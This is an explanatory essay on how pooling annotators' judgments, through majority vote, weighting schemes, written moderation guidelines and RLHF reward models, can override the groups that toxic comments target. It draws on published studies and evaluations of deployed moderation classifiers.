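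Fleisig and colleagues suggest a better trigger, a difference between the targeted group's predicted rating and the majority's. This would catch the insult, the compliments and the comedian's joke, but not a sarcastic remark about a football manager that annoys deaf and hearing readers equally often. They also recommend extra care when members of the targeted group are likely to disagree with each other.

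A review only helps if the reviewer can see what the majority missed. A hearing moderator who judges as the hearing annotators do would call the compliments toxic 30 per cent of the time, so would usually let them through. The program could show the moderator the deaf readers' predicted rating, or the news site could ask deaf reviewers. But *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* warns that repeatedly reading abuse about one's own group does psychological harm. It recommends fair pay, clear warnings, mental-health support and voluntary participation. The workload may also be large, since annotators disagreed on half of the posts in that paper's test data.

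### Whose judgment should weigh more

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for relying on the targeted group. Its members usually know most about the harms it faces, and harmful posts affect them most. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to separate these two reasons. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgments of a language model's answers to adjust the model, but its distinctions also fit toxicity labels. Annotators can provide *evidence*, in which case their answers count because they are informed about some fact. They can have *authority*, which means their answers count because of who they are, whether or not a correct answer exists. Or their work can be an *extension* of the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider.

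Group members' knowledge is a reason to give their judgments extra weight, whether they find a comment toxic or harmless. A deaf reader may recognise a compliment that deaf people are tired of hearing, or a joke that deaf people often make about themselves. This knowledge is directly relevant to whether the comment demeans deaf people, but not to whether the news site's typical reader would object.

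The argument that the people most affected have more at stake is harder to turn into weights. In Coyne's account, annotators gain authority by being a random or representative sample of the general population, and the organisation must also agree to be bound by their judgments. This supports matching the annotator pool to the population, but not giving one group full weight. Giving extra weight to the people most affected requires another principle, such as fairness.

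Coyne also mentions a common defence of majority rule, that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. Deaf annotators will often be in the majority on comments about football or politics, but they will nearly always lose on comments that divide deaf from hearing readers. The defence is therefore weakest for the comments in which they have the most at stake.

Matching the population would also leave some groups with less protection. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated moderation using 16,221 Americans' answers about whether to remove online comments, from the same survey that Gordon and colleagues used. In the basic version, they drew teams of 20 moderators with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment, a randomly selected team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. Chen and Lee then measured how much of the toxicity each group perceived had been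 removed.

When the team matched the American population, Black respondents had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups, and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents had a smaller one than other respondents. LGB respondents caught up only when they made up about 40 per cent of the team. When five moderators voted on each comment, LGB respondents had to make up about 70 per cent of the team to catch up, and Black respondents had to make up about 60 per cent to catch up with white respondents.

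Being outnumbered cannot fully explain this, because a group with 60 or 70 per cent of the seats is already the majority. Few people had rated the same comment, so Chen and Lee had to estimate most of the votes for the five-moderator version. They measured how toxic each group found comments on all subjects, so the results do not show what share of the votes LGB people would need on comments about LGB people. Still, the simulation gives reason to doubt that proportional weights protect every group equally.

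Critics of giving a group's judgments extra weight point out that its members disagree with each other. Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from modelling single characteristics such as gender, but *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that richer combinations of characteristics help explain annotators' answers. That result gives limited support to weighting by group, because an operator who gives extra weight to "deaf readers" is using a single characteristic.

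Giving the group full weight can also let a majority override a minority again, this time within the group. If 55 per cent of deaf readers object to a comment, a threshold of 0.5 overrides the other 45 per cent. Deaf people who use sign language might regularly outvote those who do not. Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly for this reason, and their system shows each juror's position among all members of the group. The verdict must still favour one side, but the operator can see how many members it overrides.

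Group membership can be disputed. Someone who lost their hearing at 70 may not identify as deaf, while the hearing child of deaf parents may be more familiar with the compliment about speaking well. Datasets usually rely on annotators' self-reports. A platform that gives some groups' judgments extra weight must decide whether to accept these reports, and people who want to influence its decisions would have a reason to claim membership.

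Some posts set two groups against each other. For example, a comment might claim that religious schools teach children to despise gay people, and perhaps 20 per cent of gay readers and 70 per cent of religious readers would call it toxic. A rule that gives full weight to one targeted group would flag or clear the comment depending on which group the detector names. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with such posts. When it detects several targeted groups, it pools their members, so the larger group has more influence. With 70 religious and 10 gay annotators, the average is 64 per cent, and the gay annotators are again a minority whose judgment the program overrides. Weighting the two groups equally would give 45 per cent, which is close enough to the threshold to be a weak basis for either decision.

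Finally, somebody has to choose the weights. Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator could leave out a relevant group, or fill a jury with racists, which would produce a racist classifier. A platform could also blame an unpopular decision on the jury, even though it picked the jurors. They recommend publishing the composition of the jury and letting anyone test how other juries would decide.

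Fleisig and colleagues also warn that an operator who chooses a jury by hand may not recognise whom a post targets, or may pick jurors who confirm the operator's view. Their program selects the group automatically, which removes the operator's discretion over individual posts. But the developer has still decided that the targeted group's judgment matters and which groups the program can detect.

These objections also apply to majority vote, because its weights depend on whom the dataset builder recruited. Those weights are harder to challenge because nobody has had to state or defend them.

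### One written standard

A platform could avoid weighting groups by writing down what it considers toxic. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which asks people for their own views, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks them to apply written guidelines. They consider both legitimate but warn against mixing them, because the resulting data would neither record opinions properly nor apply one standard consistently. For moderation they favour the prescriptive approach, since a company needs software that enforces its policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about moderation data. In Coyne's terms, annotators following such guidelines extend the judgment of whoever wrote the policy.

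Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines reduce disagreement. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which has the same reference points as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
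| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but a short definition did not. Annotators given only the definition evidently relied on their own views. Annotators for many toxicity datasets also get little more than a definition, so their labels probably mix personal opinion with attempts to follow a rule.

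High agreement does not show that the standard is good. If the guidelines said that compliments are never toxic, all five annotators could agree that the comment about the head teacher was harmless. Annotator A's objection would then be missing even from the annotator-level labels, because she would have followed the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues recognise that minority views may be disregarded if marginalised people have no part in choosing the standard.

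A different rule would have the opposite effect. Suppose deaf people helped write the guidelines, which now define praise as demeaning if it expresses surprise at a disabled person's competence. If four hearing annotators applied that rule to the comment, the vote might be five to none for "toxic". A written standard can therefore apply a small group's judgment to every label, even when there are no deaf annotators on the panel. A second rule could protect people's jokes about their own disability, provided annotators can see who wrote them.

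Röttger and colleagues expect that the guidelines will not cover every post and that annotators will sometimes have to use their own judgment. They recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work. They also argue that a written standard creates accountability because people can read it and object to it, though this requires the standard to be public. They mention a 300-page set of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which became known in 2021 through a whistleblower.

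A platform can combine written guidelines with predictions of each group's judgment. For example, if the ratings predicted for deaf readers on backhanded compliments repeatedly differ from the labels the guidelines produce, the platform has a reason to ask deaf people whether its rule on such compliments is wrong.

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and deciding for each one whether annotators serve as evidence, as an authority or as an extension of the designers. The news site could ask deaf people whether the comment about the head teacher is demeaning, and use a published policy to decide what happens to demeaning comments. Chen and Lee's data suggest that these questions need to be separated. Women in the survey asked for more removals than men, and Asian respondents asked for more than white respondents, although neither women nor Asian respondents rated the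 same comments as more toxic.

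## What deployed moderation tools and language models do

The group-conditioned models and imaginary juries described above are research systems. A news site screening comments today would more likely use a ready-made classifier or a general language model. Either would return a score or a yes-or-no answer, with no indication of whether deaf readers would agree.

### What the tools return

Perspective API remains in service until the end of 2026, but Jigsaw set February as the last month for new usage requests and offers no help with migration. The service scores comments on several attributes, which a vendor profile, *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, lists as toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and profanity. "Identity attack" comes closest to a group's perspective, but it concerns whether a comment attacks people for their identity, not whether those people would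 feel attacked.

According to OpenAI's guide *Moderation*, the company's free endpoint returns an overall flag and, for each of thirteen categories, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 40 per cent of readers would object, and the output has no field for disagreement or for a particular group's view. The hate category covers disability, but only when the content expresses, incites or promotes hate. The comment about the head teacher would probably fall outside it, even if most deaf readers found the comment demeaning.

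OpenAI advises operators to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions. It also warns that scores may shift when it upgrades the model. An operator who tuned a cut-off to match one group's judgment would have to recheck it after each upgrade.

Llama Guard is a series of open classifiers from Meta that screen chatbot conversations. According to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), Llama Guard 3 labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories it violates, and Llama Guard 4 also screens images. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several related classifiers, including Aegis-Guard, which comes in a "Defensive" and a "Permissive" version. Choosing between the two versions is like choosing a threshold, with the same trade-off between missed and amplified harm.

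Some classifiers, such as ShieldGemma, apply a written policy, so the operator can write a group's judgment into that policy. The news site could include a rule on backhanded compliments, for example. Checking whether the classifier applies the rule as deaf readers would requires comments that deaf people have rated.

Little is public about who labels the training data. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) mentions real-world data without personal identifiers, "expert annotation" and synthetic examples. It does not describe the experts' identities or explain how OpenAI settles their disagreements. OpenAI may employ ingroup annotators without announcing it. It is also unclear whether any other company uses them for a deployed classifier.

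Classifiers can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. To counter this, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with a group for a hateful example or an object, such as a black blanket, for a harmless one. It reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data for an earlier version of its classifier raised the average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all cut-offs and has a maximum of 1. The templates determined the correct labels, so no member of any group had to judge the sentences. The method can weaken a misleading association with a word, but it cannot reveal which remarks a group dislikes, such as a certain compliment to deaf people.

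### Testing the tools against ingroup labels

Suvarna and colleagues ran existing tools on the 669 test posts of *ModelCitizens* and counted the ingroup's labels as correct. About 40 per cent of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a program that called every post harmless would score about 60 per cent. Perspective did slightly worse than that:

| System | Accuracy | F1 | Toxic posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
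|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 20.6 | 87% | 11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 32.2 | 78% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 56.3 | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 69.0 | 11% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 69.6 | 12% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 71.2 | 6% | 46% |
| Llama trained on ingroup labels | 75.2% | 71.8 | 21% | 27% |

The paper reports the first two columns of results, and the last two follow from them approximately. If *E* is the share of posts a system got wrong and F1 is a fraction, the share of posts it correctly flagged is

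E × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

Perspective's error rate, *E*, is 0.414 and its F1 is 0.206, which together imply that it correctly flagged about 5.4 per cent of the test posts as toxic. If 40 per cent of the test posts are toxic, it caught about one toxic post in seven.

Llama Guard 3 and o4-mini have almost the same accuracy but make different errors. Llama Guard 3 missed half of the posts that the targeted groups found toxic, while o4-mini caught nearly all of them but also flagged almost half of the harmless posts. If a platform switched from Perspective to o4-mini, its errors, judged by the ingroup's labels, would change from mostly missed harm to mostly amplified harm.

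The results also vary by group. On posts about Black people, Perspective scored 50.7 per cent and o4-mini 74.6 per cent. On posts about LGBTQ+ people, o4-mini scored 62.1 per cent, below the roughly 66 per cent that a program would get by calling every post harmless. Each group had only about 70 posts, so these scores are rough.

The tools did worse on posts with a surrounding thread. Perspective scored 57.3 per cent, OpenAI's endpoint 61.1 per cent and o4-mini 65.2 per cent. For the first two, Suvarna and colleagues combined the earlier comment, the statement and the reply into one text, so part of the drop may come from scoring the whole thread when the annotators had judged a statement within it.

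### Why the low scores do not prove that voting is to blame

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that the tools' low agreement with ingroup labels may come from relying too heavily on outgroup labels. The paper doesn't test this, because it scores the tools only against ingroup labels. If Perspective matched outgroup labels much better than ingroup labels, that would support their explanation, but if it matched both equally badly, the cause would have to be something else.

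The direction of the errors also fits poorly with that explanation. Outsiders in *ModelCitizens* saw harm more often than the targeted groups did, so a tool that had copied their judgment should flag too much, but Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint flagged only about 12 and 14 per cent of the posts. The three proprietary language models did tend to over-flag, as the outsiders did, but the prompt may have encouraged this, since its question was whether a statement was "harmful", with no mention of the targeted group.

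Another likely cause is that the tools measure something different from what the annotators were asked to judge. The annotators were asked about harm to a community, which covers even mild stereotypes. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that classifiers similar to Llama Guard detect hateful and toxic content accurately but often miss stereotypes about groups. A classifier can miss a stereotype that every annotator would have objected to, because its developer never asked them about stereotypes.

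Suvarna and colleagues counted a post as toxic when its Perspective score reached 0.7, and a lower cut-off would have caught more of the toxic posts. The ingroup's labels are also uncertain, since each depends on three people who often disagreed, so even an excellent model of the group's views would not reach 100 per cent.

Much of the gap between the existing tools and the ingroup-trained model probably comes from the tools' lack of training on this task, since the Llama model trained only on outsiders' labels scored 72.3 per cent and also beat every existing tool.

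All these results are from 2025. OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 still describes a moderation model from September 2024, so the result for its moderation endpoint may still hold. Newer language models have replaced o4-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and nobody appears to have published results from the same test on them.

### Newer tests of language models

Whether language models treat groups differently is easier to measure than whether they agree with each group. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated how readily models call a comment hateful depending on the group it targets. The models were generally less likely to call comments targeting gay people hateful than the statistical analysis predicted, and most were more likely to do so for comments targeting Jewish people. For comments targeting Black people, models that scored higher on an index of general ability tended to have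 higher thresholds for calling a comment hateful, while all the lower-scoring models had lower thresholds. An operator who upgrades to a more capable model may therefore change which errors Black readers face.

In *ModelCitizens*, LGBTQ+ annotators rated posts about their own group as less toxic than outsiders did, so a model with a high threshold for flagging such posts might be closer to their view. It might also be overlooking abuse, and only ratings from members of the group can show which is the case.

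Tests that swap one group for another have a related limit. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases about seven groups, including disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the 553 sentence templates that name a group, 421 have the same wording and correct label for all seven, so a model should give the same answer whichever group the sentence names. This is a fair test for open insults, but some remarks offend only certain people. Telling a teacher "you speak so well, I'd never have known" may hurt her if she is deaf or an immigrant, but makes little sense if she is gay. HateCheck allows for some of these differences, with 81 templates for reclaimed slurs that apply only to particular groups.

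An operator can also ask a general language model to judge from a group's point of view. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) sets up 30 model judges for the safety of AI-generated images, one for each combination of characteristics, such as Asian women of Generation X. One version of the prompt contains only instructions and the characteristics to consider, while the other adds examples of people's actual ratings. These examples give the model some evidence to work from. Prompting with an identity alone encourages the stereotypes that Occhipinti and colleagues found.

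### How pooled preferences become one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also pools people's judgments, and this can override a small group even without a vote. Raters compare two possible chatbot answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a single score, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

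*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) explains that these numbers typically follow the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is

P(B preferred) = σ(rᴮ − rᴬ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot for a note welcoming the new head teacher. Answer A praises how well she speaks, and answer B praises her plans for the school. If 80 per cent of deaf raters and 30 per cent of hearing raters prefer B, and 13 per cent of raters are deaf, then 36.5 per cent of all raters prefer B. The rewards that fit best satisfy

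rᴮ − rᴬ = ln(0.365 / 0.635) ≈ −0.55

With deaf raters alone, the difference would be +1.39. The pooled reward model therefore gives a higher score to the answer that most deaf raters reject. It has no information about who will read the note, so it cannot rank the answers differently for deaf and hearing readers.

The next step can magnify the majority's advantage. Developers usually add a penalty, with a strength called β, for moving the chatbot too far from its original behaviour. Under the standard form of this penalty, the ideal trained chatbot multiplies its original odds of writing B instead of A by

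exp((rᴮ − rᴬ) / β)

If it originally wrote the two answers equally often, the result depends on β as follows:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of notes using answer B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |

The chatbot's answers reflect the split among raters only when β is 1. With a weak penalty, it almost never gives an answer that more than a third of raters preferred. The example leaves out everything else a chatbot learns from, but *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training against a single reward model tends to make outputs more uniform.

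Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It captures the same preferences, so it still pools raters' judgments. Other developers replace some human ratings with written principles, which avoids the pooling but makes the result depend on who wrote the principles, as with any written moderation standard.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared existing reward models with people's opinions on controversial topics. The models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to favour a target group's preferences did not solve the problem. These findings are consistent with the example, but they do not show that pooling is the cause, since a reward model may also inherit bias from the language model it was built on.

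Overall scores can hide such biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and analysed five closely. Leading models favoured answers that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypical answers about gender and profession. These tendencies cancelled out, so overall bias scores were near zero. The study categorised the people described in the text, not the raters, so it does not measure whose preferences the models had learned.

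### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested the effect of changing who provides the ratings. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. All the prompts concerned gender, and some insulted women, so women were often the targeted group.

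Women tended to see more toxicity. The odds that a man gave a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times a woman's. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18 per cent less toxic, but the figure is a difference in odds, not in ratings. In *ModelCitizens*, by contrast, women rated posts about women as less toxic than outsiders did. Both studies can be right, because Ali and colleagues used chatbot responses and asked participants for their own judgments.

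The researchers then used DPO to train seven open language models, some on women's toxicity ratings and some on an equal number of men's. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on average. In similar comparisons, GPT-4o-mini rated answers as more emotionally aware when models were trained on ratings from white rather than Black participants, or from liberal rather than conservative ones.

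No comparison used the groups' own judgments of the finished models. Two human experts rated 50 responses to check GPT-4o-mini's scores, and agreed with them about 85 per cent of the time. That supports the scores in general, but does not show that women would find the models trained on women's ratings less toxic. If GPT-4o-mini's scores are closer to women's ratings than to men's, it will rate those models as less toxic whatever other readers think.

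A second experiment compared ways of handling disagreement. Each figure is the change in toxicity relative to the same models without this training, so a larger reduction is better:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

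Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement carries information and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. The second conclusion is doubtful because averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average also reduces them to one number and hides who dissented.

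A simpler explanation is that majority vote discards information when few people rate each response on a five-point scale. Each response had 3.1 raters on average. If three people answer "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", there is no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. The vote then amounts to picking one rater's answer, which would explain why it did little better than using a single rater. An average would give "neutral", which reflects all three answers.

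Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels as voting did, and the researchers report no adjustment for this. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the responses, so the unanimous set contained only around 260 of the 1,761, which may be why it had so little effect.

When the researchers merged the five-point scale into yes or no and left out neutral ratings, the reduction fell from 0.242 to 0.198. The same loss may occur when a dataset builder reduces four or five answer options to "toxic" and "not toxic".

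The experiment on disagreement measured toxicity only overall, not as women, Black participants or any other group perceived it. It also counted every fall in toxicity as an improvement, so it could not detect amplified harm. A chatbot that avoided the subject of women might score very well. Dividing the ratings by group would still leave some pooling, because a model trained on women's ratings has to combine them, and women agreed with one another no more than men did (an alpha of 0.38 for both).

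Later research does not always involve the groups being discussed. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) reused the *DICES* ratings and had no human annotators or evaluators of its own. To test whether a group's judgment still affects a chatbot's answers after training, researchers would need to ask members of the group to rate the chatbot's answers about them, alongside answers from a chatbot trained on pooled ratings. There seems to be no public evidence that a company has deployed a chatbot trained on separate groups' ratings, or one that gives extra weight to the judgments of the people an answer is about.
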